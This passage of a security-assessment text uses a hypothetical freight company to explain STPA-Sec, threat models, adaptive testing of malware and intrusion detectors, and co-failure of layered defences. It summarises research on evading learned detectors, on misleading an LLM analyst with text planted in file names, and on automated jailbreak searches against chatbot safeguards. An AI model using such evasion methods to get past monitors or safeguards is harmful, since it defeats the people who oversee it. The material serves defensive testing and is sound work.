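A company that has replaced an ordinary component with a learned one can ask more narrowly what an attacker can now do that was impossible or harder before. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) developed a method for answering this question, mainly by studying databases.

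The assessor first finds the learned components, notes what information now flows through them that did not before, and checks whether worst-case performance has worsened. The assessor then identifies which attacks these changes allow. Schuster and colleagues consider poisoning, leaks of training data, and inputs designed to cause errors. Finally, the assessor works out whether a real attacker could carry out the attack through the whole system. This step is necessary because, for example, a database user can't query the model inside the database directly and sees only how long each request takes.

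That is enough for some attacks. BAO, a component that chooses how a database will run each query, learns from recent queries and so tends to run familiar ones faster. Schuster and colleagues showed that one user could time a query to infer whether the database had run it recently. For 47% of the 167 queries they tried, an attacker could conclude with more than 90% precision that the query had not run recently, but would detect only about 15% of the cases in which it had not. Another attack targeted ALEX, a learned index for finding records that is fast on average but has poor worst-case bounds. A carefully chosen series of insertions crashed a machine with 16 GB of memory within seconds.

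Schuster and colleagues found that learning adds much more risk when several users who don't trust one another share the component. In effect, everyone who sends files to the freight company shares its file detector and can influence it through retraining, which they could not do with a fixed list of known malicious files.

In the databases that Schuster and colleagues studied, a bad prediction slows the answer but leaves it correct, so they looked for attacks on speed and secrecy. In a security product such as a detector, the prediction is the answer, so an assessor must also ask how an attacker could make it wrong. The method covers only weaknesses that learning has added, so it will also miss any that the old component shared.

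### Looking for unsafe actions with STPA-Sec

The freight company can also begin with the losses it most wants to avoid and work backwards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety method that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if no part breaks. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) adapts it as STPA-Sec, in which analysts identify what in the structure of a system allows a loss before considering who might exploit it.

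The assessor first names the losses, which here are stolen contracts and halted deliveries, and then the hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to them. There are three obvious hazards: an intruder controls a connected machine, a machine that the business needs is offline, or the detectors treat malicious activity as normal. The map then serves as the control diagram. For each control action on it, Leveson and Thomas list four ways to cause a hazard:

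- failing to take the action
- taking it when it is harmful
- taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopping it too soon or continuing it for too long

They insist on stating the context, because few actions are always unsafe. For example, isolating the contracts server is correct if an intruder is on it. Applied to the freight company, the method yields at least three unsafe actions:

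1. The response agent isolates the contracts server when no intruder is on it.
2. The response agent leaves an infected laptop connected because the analyst has closed its alert.
3. The retraining script trains the detectors on wrong verdicts.

The last step is to work out how each could happen. An attacker who controls one laptop could cut off the healthy server by making strange but harmless connections to it at night. The network detector correctly reports unusual traffic, the analyst reasonably calls it malicious, and the agent isolates the server as well as the laptop. Each part behaves much as its supplier promised, so testing the parts separately might never reveal the problem. A new backup job could cause the same stoppage without an attacker. To guard against both, the company could require evidence from a server itself, or a person's approval, before the agent isolates it.

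The attacker could keep the infected laptop connected by putting text in a file name or command to mislead the analyst into a "benign" verdict. Testing is needed to establish how often this works. The mistake could last because, as the diagram shows, the agent receives information about suspicious traffic only through the analyst. Once the analyst closes the alert, the agent cannot tell an infected laptop from a clean one. The company could send the network detector's scores directly to the agent and reopen the alert if the copying continues.

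Retraining is also a control action, because it determines how both detectors will behave for the next month. The script's only labels are the analyst's verdicts. If the company also uses those verdicts to check the new detectors, a detector that has learned the analyst's mistakes will appear to be accurate. If the script runs on the first of the month and staff correct a verdict on the third, the detectors keep the error until the following month. The company could delay retraining until staff have checked a sample of verdicts, and test each new detector on files that the analyst did not label.

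*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) gives some evidence on how well the method works for systems that contain AI. It describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in which one team defended a swarm of AI-controlled surveillance drones and another planned attacks on it, both using versions of STPA-Sec. The attackers devised 21 attacks. The defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. The drones would leave their route to investigate anything ambiguous, so in one successful attack the attackers created ambiguous signals in one place to draw a drone away from the real threat in another. An intruder might use false alarms against the freight company in the same way.

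The exercise suggests that STPA-Sec directs attention to the whole system. Walsh and colleagues cite earlier research from their institute, which found that people attacking generative AI in tests tend to focus on the model and lose sight of real harm. But every participant used some form of STPA-Sec, so the exercise can't show that the method finds more than an attack graph would. The defenders' record also gives reason not to assume that a finished list of unsafe actions is complete.

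STPA-Sec doesn't estimate how likely an unsafe action is, because it reasons from the worst case. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* adds that the method can overlook security problems that are not safety problems, such as breaches of confidentiality. It helps that the freight company has listed contract theft as a loss, but a diagram of orders and feedback might still omit a forgotten copy of the contracts on somebody's laptop. *RL-STPA* (2026) points out that the method's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting when reinforcement learning has produced the controller. If the response agent leaves infected machines connected, the cause may be a reward that penalised downtime too heavily in training, which the diagram would not show.

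A small company probably doesn't need every method. STPA-Sec suits the response agent and the retraining script, because their actions can cause harm directly. An attack graph is more useful where an intruder has to break into several machines, and the list of assets helps most with components that the company bought and can't inspect.

### Writing the threat model

The map shows where an attacker could act. A threat model is a statement of what a particular attacker wants, knows, can touch and can afford to try. Bitton and colleagues give detailed categories for goals, knowledge and access. For example, they separate an attacker who can see a model's score from one who sees only its decision. But their threat model has no entries for the attacker's budget or for who moves first, and their rules describe querying only as "full" or "limited". A test needs all six of these fields:

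| Field | Entry for one attacker on the freight company | What a test result might hide if the field is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Copy the customer contracts and stay undetected for a week | Some files that passed the detector may no longer work as malware |
| Knowledge | Knows which file detector the company bought, but not the analyst's instructions | The tester may have known less than a real attacker would |
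| Access | Sees scores on a bought copy of the detector; can email any employee; chooses file names and commands once inside | The attack may rely on scores or data that a real attacker could never see |
| Attempts | Unlimited on the bought copy; 20 emails to the company | The success rate may be per file or per attacker |
| Cost | £5,000 and two weeks' work | The attack may have needed a budget that few criminals have |
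| Who moves first | The company retrains; the attacker then probes the new detector by email and chooses a method | The detector may have faced only attacks designed for its predecessor |

Suppose a tester reports that the file detector caught 97% of 1,000 disguised files, and nobody has recorded how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker with one attempt would succeed 3% of the time. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

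1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

An attacker who first tests files on a bought copy would almost certainly succeed, provided that the copy behaves like the company's retrained version. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since files disguised in the same way tend to pass or fail together, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who guesses. The 97% is therefore compatible with either a negligible or a serious risk, and testing more files would not show which.

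The order of moves in a test can mislead in the same way. Suppose a supplier gathers files that fooled last month's detector, trains a new one on some of them, and reports that it catches 96% of the rest. The supplier moved last in that test, but in use the attacker can probe the new detector before choosing a disguise. The 96% is therefore the detection rate for attackers who keep using last month's methods.

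## Testing a detector against an attacker who adapts

The supplier's 95% figure for the file detector comes from a fixed test set, so it does not measure how hard it is for an adaptive attacker to find a file that gets through. Two detectors could each flag 950 of the same 1,000 malicious files, yet an attacker might get a malicious invoice past one with a trivial change and need weeks to get it past the other.

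A highly accurate detector is not necessarily resistant to attack. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes the relationship between accuracy and robustness as poorly understood, and attributes many claims of robustness to weak testing. Defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, and all twelve failed.

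### Running the test

An adaptive test has five steps:

1. Freeze the detector.
2. Write down the threat model.
3. Let a tester search for altered attacks that the detector passes, within a stated budget.
4. Check that each altered attack still works as an attack.
5. Report success against the number of attempts.

The assessor has to freeze the detector's threshold as well as its model. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) ran two detectors that set their thresholds from a random sample of data. They ran each detector ten times on each of four datasets, changing only the random sample. In the worst case, one detector's true alarm rate varied by 70 percentage points. If the threshold can move during a test, the assessor can't tell whether the attack or the threshold caused a change in the results.

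The budget should limit how many attempts the tester makes and how much the tester may alter. For the freight company's file detector, the tester should count attempts on a bought copy separately from emails to the company, because the company could notice only the emails.

Suppose the tester starts with 200 malicious files that the detector flags. (A file that the detector already misses needs no disguise.) After up to 1,000 attempts each on the bought copy, the tester has altered versions of 130 files that score below 0.7. When the tester runs them in a sandbox, 14 no longer do any harm, which leaves 116 successes, or 58%. The full result might look like this:

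| Attempts allowed per file | Share of flagged files that got through and still worked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 58% |

The share is still rising at 1,000 attempts, so an attacker with more time would probably do better. The company also has to add back the files that needed no disguise. If the detector misses 5% of malicious files as they are, the share that gets past it after 1,000 attempts is

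0.05 + 0.95 × 0.58 ≈ 0.60.

### What repetition does to a small chance

Even a 1% chance of success per attempt adds up over a long search. By the formula used earlier for 20 attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher. It would be lower if success depended mainly on which malicious program the attacker started with. Suppose one program in ten has a 10% chance of getting through on each attempt and the other nine have none. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts with each program, only about 10% of the programs will have got through. The figure would also be lower if the defender noticed a run of similar files and blocked the sender.

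Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure teaches the attacker enough to add a tenth of a percentage point to the next attempt's chance. The chance of success within 100 attempts is then above 99%, and it passes one half at the 29th attempt, compared with the 69th if each attempt's chance stayed at 1%. Since both effects can occur together, the tester should run the whole search rather than extrapolate from the success rate of a single attempt.

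### "The Adaptive Arms Race"

In most adaptive tests, a person studies the defence and tailors an attack to it by hand. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) instead uses reinforcement learning to tune the attack as it interacts with the defence, then trains the defence in the same way. The attacker can submit inputs to a model and see its decisions, but not its scores or inner workings.

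They describe the contest as an Adversarial Markov Game, which they write as

⟨i, S, O, A, τ, r, γ⟩.

Here i denotes a player, either the attacker or the defender. S is the set of game states, and O is the part of the state each player can observe. A is the set of actions each player can take, and τ gives the probability of moving from one state to another after an action. Each player has a reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets the weight given to later rewards. The players take turns, and queries from ordinary users count as moves by nature.

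In the experiments, the model classifies images. The attacker wants an image x that is as close as possible to an original image x₀ but that the model puts in a class of the attacker's choosing:

minimise d(x, x₀) subject to C(x) = target class,

where d is the distance between two images and C(x) is the model's decision. The defender sees only the content of each query and doesn't know who sent it. It can answer truthfully or mislead the sender by giving the second most likely class.

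Tsingenopoulos and colleagues consider a model that always answers truthfully. They prove that an attacker using HSJA, an established attack, will end up with an image close enough to count as a success, even if the model's training included altered images. They argue that the same holds for similar attacks. The defender therefore needs an active defence, one whose answers depend on earlier queries. But if that defence follows a fixed policy, the attacker can learn to beat it by trial and error, so the defence has to learn as well.

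The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used HSJA and another established attack, BAGS, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded if it ended within a distance of 3 from the original, having started on average 20 away for CIFAR-10. These are the success rates over 100 test attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with ordinary training:

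| Attack | Active defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learned | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed by hand | 0% | 7% |
| Learned | Fixed by hand | 93% | 85% |
| Standard | Learned | 0% | 0% |
| Learned | Learned, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Learned, then frozen | Learned | 0% | 0% |
| Both learning, best result for the attacker | | 5% | 23% |
| Both learning, best result for the defender | | 0% | 1% |

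An assessor who tried only the standard attacks on the hand-set defence would have reported success rates of 0% and 7%, but attacks that learned succeeded 93% and 85% of the time. A test that stopped at 1,000 queries would also have made the defence look much safer than one that ran to 5,000, because the learned version of HSJA found adversarial examples closer to the original as it made more queries. Their average distance from the original was 5.68 after 1,000 queries, 3.61 after 2,000 and 2.12 after 5,000.

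A published defence called Blacklight did little better. Standard attacks beat it 0% and 15% of the time, and learned attacks 98% and 78%. Training the model on altered images helped only a little, as learned attacks still succeeded 81% and 86% of the time with the hand-set defence in place. The learned defence was much stronger. When both sides were learning, the attacker's best success rates ranged from 1% to 36% across both sets of images. The defence also had little effect on ordinary users, since the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of its original 91.7%, even when nobody was attacking.

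Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can find optimal defences, "but only after they devised optimal attacks too". They reason that a defender can hold the best attack fixed and then learn a best response, the policy that does best against it. This is a good reason to put effort into the attack, because a defence trained only against weak attacks learns to stop only those.

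It is too strong as a claim about optimal defences, because a best response to one attack may do badly against another. Something like this happened in the experiments, where the defence that had learned to stop every standard BAGS attack let through 30% of attacks once a new attack had been trained to beat it. Success rates rose and fell in this way before levelling off. The researchers take the levelling off as a sign of equilibrium, but acknowledge that the usual convergence guarantees don't hold when both sides learn at once. Their "optimal" policy is also the best one they found in at most 30 trials of different settings.

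It is also unclear how far the numbers apply to security products. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues leave malware and network intrusion to future work, and a small distance between an original image and an altered one has no obvious counterpart for a program that must still run. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests nine configurations of defences on malware detectors and concludes that training methods designed around attacks on images do not carry over to malware.

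### Results for malware, intrusion and phishing detectors

Recent tests on security data also find that many detectors fail against adaptive attackers. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, used a collection of 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and attacked them over the 30 months from July 2022. Their attackers could add material to a malicious app up to 100 times but could not remove anything. Herzog and colleagues counted how much of the malware that a detector had caught then passed as benign. For detectors with no guarantee against such additions, the averages were:

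| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the detector and adds material at random | 62% |
| Knows which features the detector reads and adds material at random | 83% |
| Searches using the detector's responses, first method | 61% |
| Searches using the detector's responses, second method | 90% |
| Knows the whole model | 96% |

Attackers who knew more usually did better, but one of the attackers who searched did slightly worse than the one who knew nothing. An assessor who had tried only that attacker's method would have badly underestimated the risk.

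None of the attackers evaded a monotone detector, whose score can never fall when someone adds material to an app. This follows from the mathematics of the design, so it doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. It also shows that a good defence can be developed before the best attack is known, at least against attackers who can only add material. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who removes or disguises incriminating material. A monotone detector also can't treat harmless features as evidence that an app is benign. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed malware and false alarms, the best monotone detector reached 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the best detector overall.

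Zhao and Hassan attacked intrusion detectors that represent a network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and let the attacker add up to 50 harmless-looking connections. They tested three detectors on four datasets each. In four of the twelve combinations, the detector had flagged no attack connections even before any were added. In six of the other eight, adding 20 or fewer hid every connection the detector had flagged, and in three of those six, adding two was enough.

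One of those three complete failures involved only three flagged connections, which is why it helps to report counts alongside percentages. Two combinations resisted the attack. In one, the detector still caught all 145 of its flagged connections after 50 additions, although it had failed completely on two other datasets. A company therefore can't assume that a detector that resists attack on another network will also do so on the company's network.

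The evidence on phishing is less detailed but similar. *Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (2025) found that changing only the language model that wrote the messages significantly changed the detection rate of every detector tested. The same change sometimes helped one detector and hurt another. A supplier's result for phishing written by one model may therefore not apply to phishing written by another.

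An attacker can also switch to a different kind of attack altogether. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested whether resistance to altered attacks predicts how well an intrusion detector catches new ones. Zaro originally meant to use altered attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and withheld whole families of attack from training only to check that this was reasonable. It was not. With thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 1%, the four detectors flagged these shares of attack traffic:

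| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks, altered | Families absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, while the other two are neural networks. In the figures for altered attacks, the attacker can at most roughly double a typical measurement, such as the length of a connection. Random forest and XGBoost look identical in the first two columns, but one catches nearly twice as many unfamiliar attacks as the other, so the freight company would need both tests to choose between them.

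### How a test can mislead

The most obvious problem is testing against a weak attacker. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) aimed attacks directly at four existing detectors of tampered images, and 97% to 100% of the tampered images got through. Their own detector let through 51% to 57%, but the figure rose to about 95% on two of the three sets of images when they measured the size of the alterations differently and used an attack designed for that measure. Limiting how much an attacker can change the data can weaken the attack just as much. In Zaro's study, the 1D-CNN's detection rate fell from 90.9% to 18.7% when the attacker could multiply a typical measurement by about five instead of about two. Zaro considers the larger change a stress test, not a realistic attack.

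Unrealistic alterations can make a detector look worse than it is. A detector works from features, such as a file's size or the functions it calls, and a tester can easily change a list of features into one that no working program could produce. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains that researchers therefore generally attack malware detectors by altering programs themselves. Zaro instead altered records of network traffic, and found that 74% to 93% of the altered records were inconsistent. For example, the bytes per second might not equal the total bytes divided by the duration. Correcting the inconsistencies made little difference. The 1D-CNN's detection rate rose to 94.3%, and the FT-Transformer's fell to 93.2%. Even the corrected records may not match any traffic that a real machine could send.

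Herzog and colleagues took their additions from earlier work on real apps, but they used stored data to calculate the effect of up to 100 additions, so some of their successful attacks might not have produced a working app.

Leakage is a subtler problem, in which information from the test data influences the detector or its threshold before the test. Zaro started with about 2.1 million traffic records, of which almost one in five was an exact duplicate. If the duplicates had been left in, the test would have partly measured how well the detectors remembered their training data. Even without duplicates, a random split puts traffic from the same attack in both the training and test sets. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the 1D-CNN's detection rate for altered attacks dropped from 90.9% to 80.3%.

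Leakage through the threshold can be worse. PIKACHU, one of the detectors Zhao and Hassan examined, used a threshold set with the correct answers for the test data, which no company would have in advance. With that threshold, it appeared to detect 59.6% of attack campaigns on one dataset. When Zhao and Hassan set the threshold on earlier data instead, it detected none.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the attack itself may be at fault. Zhao and Hassan couldn't run their attack at all on two of their five detectors, since the released software didn't provide what the attack needed, and they warn against counting this as robustness. Testers can check an attack by raising its budget well beyond anything realistic. If it still never succeeds, and no proof explains why, they should suspect the attack.

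After ordinary searches mostly failed to find ways to evade the two tree-based detectors, Zaro used an exact method that either finds an altered record that the detector misses or proves that none exists within the budget. It proved that at least 99.8% of the attack records it examined could not be altered to evade detection at the budget used in the table. This is much stronger evidence than a failed search, but it applies only to alterations within the budget. The same two detectors still missed 24% and 60% of the attacks from unfamiliar families.

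### Whether worst-case tests exaggerate the risk

Suppliers can reasonably object that these tests give attackers more knowledge and patience than most criminals have. Someone who sends the same malicious invoice to ten thousand companies probably won't study the freight company's detector. Zhao and Hassan partly accept this objection to their own results. An intruder can easily add a few connections, but choosing the right ones required access to the model's internals, so they describe their figures as an upper bound on how easy evasion can be.

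The objection is correct about what the numbers mean. A success rate under adaptive attack is the chance that evasion works if somebody tries it, and the company also needs to know how many attackers will try. Suppose, as before, that 40 malicious attachments a year come from intruders who could go on to steal contracts. The detector misses 5% of ordinary files and, in the invented test above, 60% after 1,000 attempts at disguise. If one intruder in twenty makes that effort, the number of attachments that get past the detector each year is

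40 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 3.1.

The figure is 2 if no attacker adapts and 24 if every attacker does. Using the adaptive result alone would overstate the expected number nearly eightfold.

However, attackers don't always need much skill. In Herzog and colleagues' study, the attacker who knew nothing about the detector succeeded 62% of the time, although it was allowed to make many additions. The share of attackers who adapt can also change with the detector, as in the earlier choice between detectors A and B, so a figure of one in twenty from last year's incidents may not hold.

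Researchers also disagree about whether to limit the attacker's budget at all. Nasr and colleagues don't, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day's work by a cluster of processors shouldn't count as secure in the way that good encryption does. This is a sensible standard for a supplier who claims a product can't be evaded. The freight company, however, is estimating losses, so it needs to know how much effort evasion takes, which a test without a budget wouldn't measure.

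A worst-case test can also understate the risk, because it covers only the attacks that were run. In Zaro, "worst-case" means the lowest detection rate among those attacks, which a stronger attack could only lower. The company should therefore report the range from 2 to 24 attachments a year, along with the share of adaptive attackers used for its central estimate of 3.1 and the budget used for the 60%. The range and the estimate count attachments that get past the file detector, not stolen contracts, because the network detector may still catch some of the intruders who sent them.

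## Measuring whether layered detectors fail together

The freight company multiplied 40 attempts a year by its detectors' miss rates of 5% and 20%, and estimated that 0.4 intrusions a year would get past both. This shortcut is common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a short program that estimates the remaining risk of an AI system by multiplying the miss rates of up to five layers of defence. It also describes where the shortcut fails. For example, if an input filter can't read transliterated Telugu, the output filter may not be able to either, and an attack written that way would then get past both.

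Co-failure means that two or more defences fail on the same input. Multiplying their individual failure rates gives the correct co-failure rate only if the failures are independent.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attacks. For each attack, let X₁ be 1 if detector 1 misses it and 0 otherwise, and define X₂ in the same way for detector 2. Both detectors miss an attack exactly when X₁X₂ = 1, so the joint miss rate is the average of X₁X₂. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). The joint miss rate is therefore

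p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

If the detectors miss 10% and 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss 2%. If ρ is 0.5, the joint miss rate is

0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08,

which is four times as high. The second layer still helps, because the better detector alone would miss 10%. It stops helping only if it misses everything that the better detector misses.

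That limit also puts a ceiling on the correlation. The joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates, here 10%, so ρ can't exceed (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.12, or about 0.67. In general, if p₁ is the lower miss rate, the ceiling is

√(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁))).

When one detector misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 50%, the correlation between their misses can be at most about 0.10. A correlation of 0.10 would therefore mean that the weaker detector caught none of the attacks the stronger one missed, even though it would look negligible in a report. An assessor should report the joint miss rate along with the correlation and its maximum possible value.

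Small correlations matter most when miss rates are low. For the freight company's two detectors, a correlation of 0.17 would raise undetected intrusions from 0.4 to 1 a year.

### Redundancy, diversity and a common attacker

Safety engineers have long dealt with the same problem through redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a job, and diversity means making those components different so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies both ideas to deliberate attacks. One example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find one another's addresses. Fires and floods at different sites are close to independent, so having 13 servers gives excellent protection against them. Attacking all the buildings would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking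 one. But if all the servers had the same software flaw, breaking into 13 would take hardly more effort than breaking into one, and only different software would help.

Littlewood and Strigini describe claims that components fail independently as "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Systems combining several versions were still a lot more reliable, on average, than single versions.

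Their model shows how the correlation can arise. Let P(x) be the probability that the next attack is x, and let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the chances that detectors A and B miss it. Even if the detectors fail independently on each particular attack, their joint miss rate over all attacks is

Σ P(x)θ_A(x)θ_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Consider three invented detectors:

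| Attack type | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | C misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 2% | 10% | 24% |
| Disguised | 20% | 42% | 60% | 4% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

B and C have the same average miss rate, so a supplier's average would not distinguish them. But A and B together miss 5.2% of attacks, while A and C miss only 0.7%. Multiplying the averages predicts 2% for either pair. Littlewood and Strigini use the term tailored diversity for choosing layers so that each is strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Choosing layers this way requires test results for each type of attack, and they complain that testers often publish only averages.

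Results by type also give an upper limit that doesn't assume independence. For each type, the pair can't miss more than its better detector does, so A and C together miss at most

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 2.4%.

The attacker can change the mix of attacks. If every attack were disguised, A and B would miss 25% of them together, and A and C would miss 1.7%. An attacker who looks for what the layers have in common acts as a common cause of failure, like a flood that reaches every pump. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, argue that the analogy with safety fails here because models of redundant components assume a fixed, if unknown, distribution of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini had acknowledged that attackers control the mix. Their formula holds for any particular mix, but the joint miss rate changes with the mix.

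### Three quantities that sound alike

Testers could try to measure co-failure by attacking each defence separately, recording where each attack succeeds and correlating the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this measures something else. They separate three quantities:

- **Shared vulnerability.** Can an attacker who tailors a separate attack to each defence achieve the same harmful goals against both?
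- **Co-failure on shared inputs.** Do both defences miss the same input?
- **Success against the assembled system.** How often does an attacker succeed when all the defences are running and the attack targets them together?

Suppose a company scans every attachment with two file detectors. An attacker can alter a password-stealing program to get it past either one, but each detector catches the version made for the other, so no file has yet beaten both. These results don't show whether the attacker could find one that does by searching against both detectors at once.

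The joint-miss formula applies only when the detectors receive the same inputs. Even a correct joint miss rate may not predict how often attacks succeed against the assembled system, because the attacker can adapt to the combination and one layer may change the input to the next.

### The experiment on chatbot safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for safeguards on chatbots. They used two small language models with public weights, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, of which Llama 2 refuses harmful requests much more readily. They put seven safeguards around each model:

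- two filters that look for unusual text in the prompt
- two probes that look for signs of a harmful request in the model's internal activity
- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses
- a standing instruction that encourages the chatbot to refuse
- an aggregator, which runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses

An automated search that accounted for the safeguard in place looked for wordings that would make the chatbot comply with 100 harmful requests. With no safeguard, it succeeded on 74% of attempts against Vicuna. The guard model cut this to 3% and the aggregator to 65%. The other five safeguards made no clear difference.

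The search involves chance, and some requests are easier than others whatever the defence. To measure how much agreement these two facts alone would produce, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard. The runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. The correlation between two safeguards would have to exceed 0.620 to be evidence about the safeguards themselves.

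None of the 21 pairs had a correlation clearly above 0.620. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five of these exceeded 0.620, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the 0.620 ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.110 or less, because the guard model blocks almost everything and so has few failures to correlate.

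The safeguards still don't fail independently, since their correlation of about 0.6 is far from zero. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from differences in how difficult the requests were, as with the disguised attacks in the earlier table. The experiment can't show that particular mechanisms share a blind spot.

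The test on shared inputs produced a more misleading result, a correlation of exactly 1 between one of the filters and one of the probes over 800 prompts. Neither had blocked any prompts, so both gave the same results as no safeguard. On Llama 2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but made little difference to which attacks succeeded, because most of what it blocked would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed could tell this only because they had also run the prompts with no safeguard.

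They then tested the assembled system and compared it with estimates composed from the separate tests. For attacks, the composed estimate is the share of requests on which the search had beaten every safeguard separately. For false refusals, it is the share of harmless requests that at least one safeguard had caused the chatbot to refuse. These are the results for Vicuna:

| Test | Composed estimate | Assembled system |
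|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, six safeguards (no guard model) | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Attacks that succeed, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| False refusals, 100 harmless requests, all seven | 60% | 83% |
| False refusals, 400 other harmless requests, all seven | 90% | 99.5% |

The difference for attacks on all seven safeguards is too small to mean anything, but the other three composed estimates are clearly too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between the safeguards.

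Chance may explain much of the gap for attacks. Two runs against the unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests, but by the joint-miss formula both succeed on only about

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%.

Counting only the requests that succeed in both runs lowers the figure by seven points, even though neither run included a safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled four pairs of safeguards and found gaps of seven to nine points. An estimate composed this way would tend to be too low even if the safeguards didn't interact, which is another reason to test the assembled system.

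The false refusals are better evidence of interaction, because they involved no search and were identical in all three runs. Of the 100 harmless requests, the assembled system refused 23 that no safeguard had caused it to refuse alone. The standing instruction and the aggregator both affect what the chatbot generates, and together they appear to cause refusals that neither causes alone. The safeguards had tended to refuse the same requests when tested separately, which kept the composed estimate at 60% instead of the 81% that independence would give, but that advantage disappeared when they ran together.

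The results also depend on the attacker and the model. A different search method, with about a thirtieth of the attempts, again found no pair clearly above its own baseline, but it beat the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the larger search. On Llama 2, attacks succeeded so rarely that the baseline varied from 0.171 to 0.504 between pairs of runs, too much for a useful comparison. Attacks on the six-safeguard system succeeded 6.3% of the time on that model, compared with a composed estimate of 1.3%. With all seven safeguards, none of 300 attempts succeeded, but the system also refused every harmless request.

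### Evidence from security products

The percentages come from chatbot safeguards, so they can't be applied to malware or network detectors. The interactions may not carry over either, because the freight company's file detector doesn't rewrite the traffic that the network detector reads, although its scores do influence the language-model analyst.

No published study appears to have measured how often learned malware or network detectors fail together while an attacker adapts to them. The closest evidence comes from tests with fixed attacks. In *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015), McAfee's antivirus engine missed 5% of the malware and Symantec's missed 10%. If their misses were independent, 0.5% of the malware would have evaded both engines, but 4% did. The correlation between their misses was therefore about 0.54, where the maximum possible with those two miss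 rates is 0.69. A detector that read audit logs, which record what programs do on a machine, caught about 80% of the malware that McAfee, Symantec and Kaspersky had all missed. This suggests that adding a layer that examines different evidence helps more than adding another product of the same kind. The comparison is imperfect because the labels came partly from a consensus of antivirus products, which don't always agree on what counts as malware.

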